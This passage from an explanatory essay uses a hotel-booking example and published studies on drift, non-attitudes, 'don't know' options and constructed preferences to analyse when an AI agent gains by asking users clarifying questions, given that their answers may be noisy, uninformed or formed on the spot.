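Storing the preference in the wrong form also makes an agent too confident. Suppose a user wants a hotel in the centre in winter and by the sea in summer, and answers correctly on seven winter trips and three summer trips. An agent that assumes one fixed intent treats the three "sea" answers as mistakes and infers a 30% error rate. By Bayes' rule, it then gives "centre" a probability of almost 99%, so it stops asking and books the wrong hotel every summer.

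If the question's wording caused the contradiction, repeating Thursday's question will keep producing Thursday's answer. An agent that counts each repeated answer as new evidence becomes overconfident, just as it does with persistent errors.

Two answers are not enough to tell these cases apart, but further answers can help.

| Explanation | Pattern in further answers |
|---|---|
| Random error | The odd answer seldom recurs, whatever the wording or the time between questions |
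| Change of mind | Later answers stay with the new choice, and disagreement grows with the time between questions |
| Wording or order | Going back to the old wording brings back the old answer |
| Wrong form | Answers agree whenever the circumstances are the same, and a model that includes the circumstances predicts them |

### When the preference changes after the answer

A user may also change their mind after the last question. Suppose they answer in March and travel in August, and let $d$ be the probability that their preference flips in between, in either direction. At an error rate of 0.1, the hotel they named is the right one in August if the answer was correct and the preference held, or if the answer was wrong and the preference then flipped to match it. The probability of this is $0.9(1-d) + 0.1d$, so the booking is worth $9 - 8d$. Booking the centre without asking is worth $7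 - 4d$, because more users switch from the centre to the sea than the other way. The value of information is the difference:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(d) = (9-8d) - (7-4d) = 2(1-2d).$$

Without drift, the answer is worth 2. Its value falls to 1.6 at $d = 0.1$ and 0.8 at $d = 0.3$. The agent gains from asking only when $d$ is below 0.25. At $d = 0.5$, the March answer carries no information about August.

An agent that treats drift as extra random error would undervalue the answer. At $d = 0.1$, the answer matches the August preference 82% of the time, so the agent would assume an error rate of 18% and value the answer at 1.2 points, overlooking that drift makes the blind guess worse too. The agent would also miss the benefit of asking closer to the trip. With drift, an answer given just before the booking takes effect is worth the full 2 points, whereas timing makes no difference if the user simply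 taps the wrong button one time in ten.

### How often people change their answers

Much of the evidence concerns moral judgments. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one person would die so that five could live. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should act, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later with the names changed. On average, 14% of ratings moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Just over half of the participants switched sides at least once.

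A third round, a week after the second, tested whether people had really changed their minds, in which case their new judgments should have lasted. But people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Less than a fifth of the changes came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma. Some of the other changes may also have been real changes of mind, but most look like random error or judgments that had never settled.

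If hotel users behaved the same way, the decision to ask would hardly depend on whether reversals were random errors or real changes of mind. Two answers with independent errors disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a 14% reversal rate implies an error rate of about 7.6%, at which an answer is worth 2.24 points. If every reversal were a real change of mind, an answer would be worth 2.16 points a week later. The explanation matters more after a contradiction, when the agent should go back to its 70% estimate for the centre if the errors are random, but follow the latest answer if the user has changed their mind. Neither calculation includes persistent errors, because the answers of a user who makes the same mistake every time never contradict each other.

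People change their answers far more often on close calls. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual choice in 10–18% of answers on controversial pairs, compared with about 1% or less on clear ones. They changed their answers more often when the two patients scored similarly under the weights the participant seemed to give factors such as waiting time and years of life gained.

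Few of these changes look like accidental taps. In the larger of the two experiments, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair). In the product-search study by Zou and colleagues, by contrast, wrong answers took barely longer than right ones.

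Boerstler and colleagues also checked how much inconsistency a poorly fitting model can create. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the predictions of each person's models, which disagreed on about 20% of all possible pairs. They then did the same for an artificial participant that followed a fixed list of rules, such as choosing whoever had waited longest and, if that was equal, whoever had more dependents. Its models still disagreed on about 12% of pairs, because they captured the rules imperfectly from about 60 answers per session. So more than half of the apparent inconsistency would have appeared even in someone who never changed how they decided.

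Consumer and health choices vary at least as much. In *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?*, participants saw 66 pairs of products seven times each and changed their choice more than twice on only 9.4% of pairs. In *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change*, people who had chosen a snack both times in one session chose it about 80% of the time at a follow-up, even though they had first done a training task meant to influence their choices. By contrast, in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants compared packages of depression treatment and maternity care, and when one comparison was repeated, they made the same choice only 57.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

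Stability also depends on how precise the answer has to be. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same yes-or-no answer when asked again whether they would take a test, but only 14 of 42 named the same price for it. An agent will probably get steadier answers by asking whether the user prefers the centre or the sea than by asking how much extra they would pay for a sea view.

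Some changes in taste are real. *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* describes people whose liking for a food changed over several days of tasting, in some groups markedly between the third and fourth days. It recommends testing for at least four days before drawing conclusions about future liking.

### Answers with no preference behind them

A user asked to choose between two identical-looking hotels may name one just to be helpful. Survey researchers call an answer like this a *non-attitude*. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

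*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's ratings of their outputs. The paper places ratings on a spectrum according to how much information they carry about what the person values. Non-attitudes carry none, constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, carry some, and genuine preferences carry the most. Measurement faults, such as a rater misreading the task, form a separate category.

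Their first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified the cases largely by content, reasoning that nobody has strong views about a greeting. But a careless rater would produce the same scores. The researchers also classified only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

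In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to have the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

They attribute these gaps to wording, which fits the reactor pair, where the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7. It fits less well for a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, where 22% of annotators' ratings changed by more than 30 points but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. If one wording had sounded worse to most people, the averages should have differed. Changes that cancel out look more like random error, or like people reacting to the words in opposite ways. No annotator rated the same wording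 twice, so we can't tell from the data how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same.

One survey tested the effect of wording directly by asking 15 people to rate two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, but the shift was statistically significant for only one of them. Two people (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on at least one pair. Even if both had moved across the entire scale, the average would have shifted by only 13 points, so others must have shifted slightly in the same direction. With so few people and only two pairs, the survey can show that wording sometimes matters but not how often.

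The paper's best-known figure, 18.6%, is the share of prompts whose majority verdict, harmful or harmless, flips when the more inconsistent annotators are removed. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to that annotator's ratings in general. They did not base the figure on repeated answers, so someone who considers some privacy requests harmless and others very harmful counts as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings tomorrow. This may be a mistake, like expecting a user to have the same hotel preference in winter and summer.

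The changed verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. Drawing a panel from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing it from the less consistent half changed the verdict for 11. The more consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so the choice of annotators matters, but the two halves may simply have different standards. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a trained model.

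### Are most contradictions harmless?

A defender of the standard model can reply that people mostly contradict themselves when they hardly care which option they get. The Boltzmann response model predicts this, and the kidney study supports it. Two experiments that repeated choices between options of nearly equal value to the participant also support it. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people made the same choice between gambles 70.8% of the time. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, the figure was 76%, yet the values implied by people's choices stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 between the first and second measurements. Someone for whom the centre is worth 10 and the sea 9.5 might likewise answer differently every week and lose at most half a point each time.

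This reply covers many of the contradictions, but probably not all. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, which is a lot for someone who is nearly indifferent. The person answering also may not bear the consequences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that two kidney patients still care about the choice between them even if the participant is indifferent.

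### Do informative questions still help?

Close calls also cause a problem when an agent tries to learn a user's tastes in few questions. The agent may use *active learning*, which means asking the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. Those questions are often comparisons between options the user likes about equally, where answers are least stable.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people who weighed up to 15 features when comparing two options. One method picked the comparison expected to reveal most about those weights, another picked the one closest to its current dividing line between the two choices, and a third picked at random. The researchers measured how well each method predicted new choices after up to 50 questions. Asking carried no penalty,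 so the results concern which question to ask, not whether to ask.

In the first set of simulations, people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some began to use only one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the first method often recovered well. When people switched to using only their most important feature after 10 questions, the first method overtook random questions within about 10 more questions. With ten features and a later change, both informative methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Both methods use earlier answers to choose later questions, so outdated answers lead to questions about the wrong things.

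The second set used simulated people whose preferences did not fit the learner's model. The learner assumed that people add up weighted features, but these people followed if-then rules, let one feature change the importance of another, or used features that the learner had no access to. When the mismatch was large, informative questions had little or no advantage. They still helped when only a few features interacted.

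The first method still beat random questions when people weighed the options consistently but sometimes made mistakes, mostly on close comparisons. But informative questions had almost no advantage over random ones when people's weights varied randomly from one question to the next.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) later found signs of several of these patterns in real people. It covered kidney-allocation choices by 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair was difficult. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests some drift, but not much, over up to two weeks.

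The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how consistent their repeated answers were, and how well the models from their different sessions agreed. For 55 people, the answers varied but the models stayed fairly stable, much like the simulated people who made mistakes after weighing the options. For 153, both were unstable, which looks more like the simulations in which informative questions lost their advantage. These counts do not show how common either pattern is, because a median split labels about half the sample unstable on each measure. The study also chose its other comparisons at random, so it could not test whether informative questions work worse for the second group.

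Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers. The unstable group's errors also tended to increase as more questions passed after training.

Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case an agent should give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and the agent should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

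## What if the user does not know the answer?

Someone who answers "centre" on Monday and "by the sea" on Thursday at least has answers to give. Other users have none, even though the question has a right answer. A person setting up email may not know which port their server uses, and a business traveller may have forgotten how much their employer will pay for a room. In the hotel example, suppose the user is booking for a friend who has a firm preference between the centre and the sea, and the user never asked which. (Someone who simply hasn't decided yet is a different case, because there is no fact for anyone to find.)

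If the agent asks "centre or sea?", this user might admit that they don't know, or they might guess. They might also leave the choice to the agent with a reply like "whatever you think", or give up and close the chat.

### How each response affects the value of asking

Let $d$ now be the share of users who don't know, and assume that not knowing is equally common whichever hotel the friend wants. If these users say so, the agent books the centre for them, which is worth 7 on average, and gets the right hotel for everyone else. The value of information is

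$$10(1-d) + 7d - 7 = 3(1-d).$$

Asking subtracts 1 point, so it is worthwhile as long as $d$ is below two thirds. If the user leaves the choice to the agent because they don't know the answer, the effect is the same.

A user who picks an answer at random is right half the time, and the agent can't tell this answer from a real one. The booking is then worth 5 on average, and the value of information falls to

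$$10(1-d) + 5d - 7 = 3 - 5d.$$

Asking is now worthwhile only when $d$ is below 0.4. The agent's guess would have been worth 7 points, so the result is 2 points worse each time a user guesses instead of saying they don't know.

Users who don't know the answer may not guess at random, and the effect depends on which answer they favour. If they all say "centre", the agent books the hotel it would have booked anyway. If they all say "sea", it sends most of their friends to the wrong place. The result is worst when users give up, because the agent loses a booking worth 7.

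| What users who don't know do | Value of information | Asking pays when $d$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Say so, or leave it to the agent | $3 - 3d$ | 0.67 |
| Always say "centre" | $3 - 3d$ | 0.67 |
| Guess at random | $3 - 5d$ | 0.40 |
| Always say "sea" | $3 - 7d$ | 0.29 |
| Give up on the booking | $3 - 10d$ | 0.20 |

### Should the agent offer a "don't know" option?

If users pressed a "don't know" button every time they would otherwise have guessed at random, the value of the question would rise by $2d$. When $d$ is between 0.4 and 0.67, adding the button would alone be enough to make the question worth asking.

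Survey researchers have tested how well such a button works. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. The researchers had invented six of the organisations. Half the participants saw a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but the survey didn't draw attention to this. On average, about 66% of the people without the button gave an opinion of an invented organisation, compared with about 30% of those who had it.

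Suppose half of hotel users don't know their friend's preference, and those users guess at these rates, choosing their answers at random. Without the button, the question is worth 0.84 points, which is less than the effort of answering it. With the button, it is worth 1.2 points.

The rate of invented opinions also depended on the organisation's name. About 85% of people without the button had a view of the "Environmental Court", and 63% did with it. For the "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name gives no hint of what it does, the figures were 40% and about 8%. Similarly, an email user may be more willing to guess about a setting called "secure mode" than one called "STARTTLS". Invented opinions were more often positive than negative for five of the six organisations. If people who don't know also lean towards "yes", the agent should ask "Does your friend want the centre?" rather than "Does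 your friend want the sea?", because a mistaken yes to the first question leaves the booking unchanged.

An agent probably can't spot guesses from how quickly people answer. Andersen and colleagues found that faster answers were more likely to be invented, which suggests that people weren't working hard to interpret the question. But among answers from the same person, one given a second faster was only about one percentage point more likely to be invented, and the average answer took about three seconds.

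Asking how sure the user is may not help much either. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), asked 4,810 people in the United States whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, and a random half could also choose "don't know". People without that option skipped 10 questions out of 19,240. People with it declined to give an opinion 15% of the time, and 38.5% chose "don't know" on the estate tax. Yet people without the option rated their confidence in their estate tax answers at an average of 3.0 on a four-point scale, where 3 meant "fairly sure". One participant, who first answered "don't know" and later got the same question without the option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

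A serious objection to offering a "don't know" option is that people who have an answer may choose the option to avoid the effort of answering. Survey researchers call this *satisficing*. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in household surveys and concluded that the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

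Elkjær and Wlezien's results suggest that some people choose "don't know" because they have no opinion and others do so to save effort. Elkjær and Wlezien also tested participants' knowledge of politics. Without a "don't know" option, the least informed people split almost evenly on keeping or abolishing the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, as one would expect if people with no opinion had been choosing at random. The least informed group's answers also moved away from an even split on abortion and infrastructure, but three of the eight questions showed no such shift. The best-informed people also chose "don't know" about 10% of the time, but the balance of their opinions barely changed on most questions, so some of them may just have been saving effort.

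For an agent, the objection is a matter of numbers. Suppose a share $s$ of the users who know the answer choose "don't know" to save effort. The question is then worth $3(1-d)(1-s)$. This still beats leaving the option out, if everyone who doesn't know would otherwise guess at random, as long as

$$s < \frac{2d}{3(1-d)}.$$

If 20% of users don't know the answer, the option helps unless more than about 17% of the others use it to avoid the question. If only 5% don't know, that limit falls to 3.5%. The option is therefore much easier to justify when the agent asks about a technical setting or another person's needs than when it asks where the user wants to sleep. Someone booking a hotel also has more reason to make an effort than someone filling in a survey, although neither study tested this.

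### REVOIR and the inattentive user

The inattentive-user test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included "I don't remember exactly" among its stock replies, so it is also relevant to users who don't know the answer. REVOIR maintained its accuracy in this test even when the simulated user dismissed most of its questions. In a version where the user could correct the agent's answer and dismissed 20% of questions, REVOIR with the smaller Llama model came within 0.004 of REIGN, the variant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty, while asking about half as many questions.

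The accuracy score doesn't depend on the length of the conversation, so a wasted question doesn't lower it. If 90% of hotel users didn't know the answer, a question would be worth 0.3 points. An agent that expected 3 points would lose an average of 0.7 points each time it asked, even if its bookings were as good as before.

The simulated user is also more like a distracted person than an ignorant one. They always know the answer and may reveal it each time they are asked, so an agent that keeps asking will probably get it. Asking again won't help if the user never knew their friend's preference. The stock replies were also easy to recognise as non-answers, but a user who confidently says "centre" without knowing looks the same as one who knows.

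### When "don't know" is a clue

A reply of "don't know" can be evidence of what the friend wants, though the calculations so far treat it as empty. Suppose friends with business in the centre usually mention it, so only 10% of users whose friend wants the centre don't know, compared with 60% of users whose friend wants the sea. Of the users who say "don't know", 72% then have a friend who wants the sea. The question is worth 2.3 points if the agent works this out and books the sea for them, but 1.2 if it treats the reply as empty and books the centre.

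*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm for finding a boundary, such as the most that the traveller's employer will pay for a room. The person answering can say yes, say no or abstain, and may answer wrongly. A traveller who half remembers the limit will be sure that €60 is fine and €400 is too much, but may hesitate at €150. The algorithm asks repeatedly about three prices and compares both the answers and the abstentions. If people abstain significantly more often at the middle price than at the lowest, the limit must be closer to the middle one, and the algorithm can discard the bottom quarter of the range.

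How much this helps depends on how abstentions and errors change near the boundary. Suppose that at distance $\Delta$ from the boundary, the probability of abstaining is roughly $1-\Delta^\alpha$ and the error rate among the remaining answers is at most roughly $\tfrac12-\Delta^\beta$, so that answers very close to the boundary may be little better than coin tosses. To locate the boundary to within $\varepsilon$, an earlier method needed on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\alpha-2\beta}$ questions, while Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and a precision of 1%, this reduces the number of questions from a million to a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gain disappears if the abstention rate is flat around the boundary. If people abstain 68% of the time at every price between €120 and €180, we can't tell from their abstentions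 where in that range the limit lies.

The algorithm assumes that repeated replies are independent, which is more realistic for a large pool of people than for one traveller, who will probably hesitate at €150 every time. With a single user, it may be more useful to learn which subjects they know about. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) covers people with a "knowledge blind spot", who can answer questions only in certain areas. *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2017) concludes that a learner should keep track of when people abstain. Suppose half of users know all their email settings and half know none, with the same points at stake as in the hotel example. The first technical question is worth 1.5 points. After a "don't know", the next one is worth nothing, but an agent that treated each answer as an independent 50% chance would still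 value it at 1.5 and ask.

### Finding out some other way

When the user doesn't know the answer, the agent can also ask another source. Standard active learning assumes a single source that always replies and is never wrong, and it ignores differences in cost. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) drops these assumptions, so the learner has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2016) treats the problem as a sequence of decisions. The agent keeps a belief about which collected answers are correct and uses it to pick the next source.

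In the hotel example, the agent could message the friend, who always knows the answer. Suppose this lowers the score by 2 points because it involves another person. If the agent contacts the friend immediately, it scores 8. If it asks the user first and contacts the friend only after a "don't know", it scores $9-2d$ on average, which is better if fewer than half of users don't know. This plan depends on users admitting ignorance, because an agent that receives a guess has no reason to contact anyone else. At $d = 0.3$, the user-first plan scores 8.4 if users admit ignorance and 7.5 if they guess at random. A "don't know" button is therefore worth up to 0.9 points here, compared with 0.6 when the agent has nobody else to ask.

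The agent might also search the user's messages for the friend's preference, or book a room with free cancellation and change it if necessary. The table compares these options, assuming half of users don't know the answer and say so. The costs and success rates are illustrative.

| Route | Assumptions | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Book the centre at once | None | 7.0 |
| Ask the user | Costs 1 | 7.5 |
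| Ask the friend | Costs 2, always correct | 8.0 |
| Book the centre with free cancellation | Half of mistakes come to light in time, and a change costs 2 | 8.2 |
| Search the user's messages | Costs 0.2, finds the answer half the time | 8.3 |

Searching first and asking the friend only if the search fails gives 8.8. These figures leave out the chance that a message dates from an earlier trip, that the user doesn't want the agent to read their messages, or that contacting the friend spoils a surprise.

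A reversible step helps only if somebody notices the mistake. A wrong email port shows up as soon as a message fails to send, but a user who doesn't know what their friend wants can't tell that the hotel is wrong. REVOIR's tests with corrections avoid this problem because the simulated user knew what they meant. With the smaller Llama model and the most generous word limits, letting the user correct answers cut questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation and added 1.3 corrections, so the user stepped in less often overall, with about the same accuracy. With the tightest limits, the total number of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

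### Users who are still learning what is good for them

Some users can't answer because they haven't tried the options enough. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case using a standard model of learning by trial and error. A *multi-armed bandit* is a row of slot machines with different average payouts, which a player can discover only by playing. In the assistive version, the user names a machine and a robot decides which one to play. The user sees the payout, but the robot sees only which machine the user names next. The average payouts are fixed, so there is a right answer that the user hasn't discovered yet.

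If the user already knows the best machine and only occasionally names the wrong one, the robot can play the one they have named most often. Its expected total loss stays finite, however long the game lasts. But Chan and colleagues prove that if the user is still learning, the same robot can get stuck on a worse machine for ever. Suppose a weekend in the centre is always worth 6 to a user, while weekends by the sea are worth 8 on average but vary with the weather. The user's first trip to the sea is rainy and worth only 2, so they ask for the centre from then on. They learn nothing more about the sea, and the agent treats every new request as confirmation that they prefer the centre.

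The robot can avoid this by occasionally playing each machine regardless of what the user asks for, and doing so less and less over time. As long as the user most often names the machine with the best average so far, the pair will eventually settle on the best one. In a simulation where the robot could either act or let the user choose, the robot best helped a user who was still learning what they liked by first exploring on their behalf, then watching what they chose, and finally keeping to the option that seemed best. When the robot assumed that the user already knew what they liked, it skipped the exploring phase.

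Users who learn better on their own aren't always easier to help. A user who sticks with a machine after a win and switches after a loss never stops making mistakes at a steady rate when playing alone. But if every payout is either a win or a loss, the user's next request reveals which one they got, so the robot can do as well as an ideal player who sees the payouts directly. For a hotel agent, this suggests that it may be more useful to ask "How was the last trip?" than "Where do you want to go next?"

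These results come from proofs and small simulations in which the robot is free to override the user. A person who asked for the centre may not accept a weekend by the sea as an experiment, so a real agent would probably have to suggest it. The experiment is also worthwhile only if the user will take enough later trips. Suppose the centre is worth 6 to this user, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the sea is worth 8 and a 70% chance that it is worth 4. A trial weekend by the sea then has an expected value of 5.2, which is 0.8 less than the centre. If that weekend shows the agent which value is right, it adds an expected 0.6 to every later trip, so the agent should suggest it only if the user is likely to travel at least twice more.

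## What if the preference forms only when the question is asked?

A user booking for a friend may not know which of two hotels the friend prefers, but the friend does prefer one. A user booking for themselves may have decided only that they want a weekend away. When the agent asks whether they want a hotel in the centre or by the sea, they picture both and choose the sea. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference* because the user formed it while answering instead of recalling it from memory.

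This user had no intent before the agent asked, so their answer can't misstate one, and the agent's 0.7 probability of the centre doesn't describe a hidden fact. At most, the 0.7 is a forecast of what the user would say if asked, and that forecast may depend on how the agent asks.

Even a perfect forecast of the user's answer would not be enough to calculate the value of asking. The agent also has to know how much the user would enjoy a hotel it booked without asking, and it isn't clear which hotel would be wrong for someone who had no preference.

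### When either hotel would do

Suppose that a share $u$ of users would be equally happy with either hotel, so both are worth 10 to them. The other users have a fixed intent, split 70 to 30 as before, and answer correctly. If the agent books the centre without asking, it scores 10 with the first group and 7 on average with the second. If it asks, it scores 10 with everyone. The value of information is therefore

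$$10 - [10u + 7(1-u)] = 3(1-u).$$

Asking is worthwhile only when $u$ is below two thirds. At $u = 0.8$ an answer is worth 0.6 points, so an agent that expects to gain 2 points by asking loses 0.4.

The agent will struggle to notice this, because every user gives a decisive answer and is happy with the hotel it books. If the indifferent users also say "centre" 70% of the time, their answers don't distinguish them from the others. The agent could find out by booking the centre for a few randomly chosen users without asking. Their average score would be $7 + 3u$, and the difference between that and 10 is the value of an answer.

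This failure is milder than guessing on a friend's behalf, because an indifferent user wastes only the effort of answering. A preference formed on the spot also need not be arbitrary, since the user may have worked out which hotel would suit them better. How useful the answer is depends on whether they worked it out or chose arbitrarily, and psychologists and economists have argued for half a century about which of the two people do.

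### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about the same bets in two ways. Each pair of bets had a safe bet, which would probably win a modest amount, and a long shot, with a smaller chance of winning a large amount. One safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot paired with it had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average.

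In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair, picking the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. If both answers came from a single preference, people would ask more for the bet they had picked. But 127 of the 173 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safe bet.

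Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

These contradictions don't look like the ones people often make on close calls. The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they picked the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if they didn't.

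The paper also tests whether random mistakes could explain the results. Its model assumes that a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The answers in the first experiment fit this model only if $p(1-p) = 0.295$, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, $p = 0.5$, mistakes should produce reversals equally often in both directions. But in 42.5% of responses, students picked the safe bet and priced the long shot higher, while in 3.1% they did the opposite.

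This rules out a single true preference with random error, but people could still have a single true preference and a biased way of naming prices. Someone might prefer the safe bet but overprice the long shot because the $16 draws their attention, in which case the agent should trust the choice and ignore the price. A third experiment makes this explanation harder to accept. Fourteen students played the bets for money, answered everything three times, and saw their earlier answers before giving the final ones. Six still reversed every time they had picked the safe bet, and five did so some of the time. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 students out of it. Six gave in after a little persuasion, three only after seeing how a trader could use their answers to drain their points, and two refused. One student in the experiment said that he used "two different models" for the two tasks and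 wouldn't change them.

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how steady such answers can be. All three times he was asked, a student preferred a 35/36 chance of 400 points to an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points. Yet he always put a higher price on the second bet, pricing it at 500, 650 and 550 and the first at 400 each time. An agent that repeated only one of these questions would have concluded that he knew exactly what he wanted. Similarly, a user booking a hotel might always choose one in the centre over one by the sea, yet always name a higher nightly price for the one by the sea.

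### How a question could produce its own answer

Fischhoff (1991), in *Value Elicitation*, sets out a range of positions on what people bring to such questions, from a worked-out value for anything anybody might ask about to a few basic values from which they must derive the rest when asked. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses the reversals to argue that people often derive their values when asked. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, describe shoppers who switch between methods of deciding. A shopper may weigh everything about two options but, given twenty, reject any that fails one requirement. Shoppers can choose different products depending on the method they use, so the choice depends partly on how the shop presents the options.

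Query theory describes the mechanism more specifically. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, propose that people decide what a thing is worth to them by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory. The first question brings up the most answers, because recalling them makes it harder to recall answers to later questions. They used the theory to explain why people who own a mug want more for it than other people would give up to get one. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug, while others think first of what they could do with the money. When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared.

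If query theory is right, asking "Would you like to be by the sea?" makes the user think first of reasons to stay by the sea, and "Would you like to be in the centre?" does the same for the centre. A user who already knows what they want will probably answer both questions consistently, but one who doesn't may lean towards whichever hotel the agent mentions first, and the agent would record that as the user's preference.

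### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether irrelevant numbers could change how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy at that price. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

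Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball. They seemed to know which product they wanted more, but not how much either was worth to them.

Another experiment tested whether people need more experience of the thing they are valuing. The researchers played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, mostly students. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises, but the gap between the groups did not narrow over nine rounds of naming prices.

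The first number also kept influencing people's answers after they were given later ones. When people heard three different noises, with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, they asked for 45 cents for the last noise. People who got the same suggestions in the opposite order asked for 63 cents, although the most recent suggestion was only 10 cents. Ariely and colleagues conclude that a first answer can be largely arbitrary and that people then keep their later answers consistent with it.

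An agent that checks a user's answers for contradictions would find none here, because the user asks for more money when the noise lasts longer, as a person with a fixed intent would. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that the preference existed before the first question, though contradictory ones are still a warning sign.

At least in the case of the noise, people did have a preference before the question. In a version with longer noises, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and people with low ones for $3.55. But their social security numbers had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. They knew roughly how bad the noise was but had no fixed way to turn that into dollars. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a follow-up by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec,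 reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

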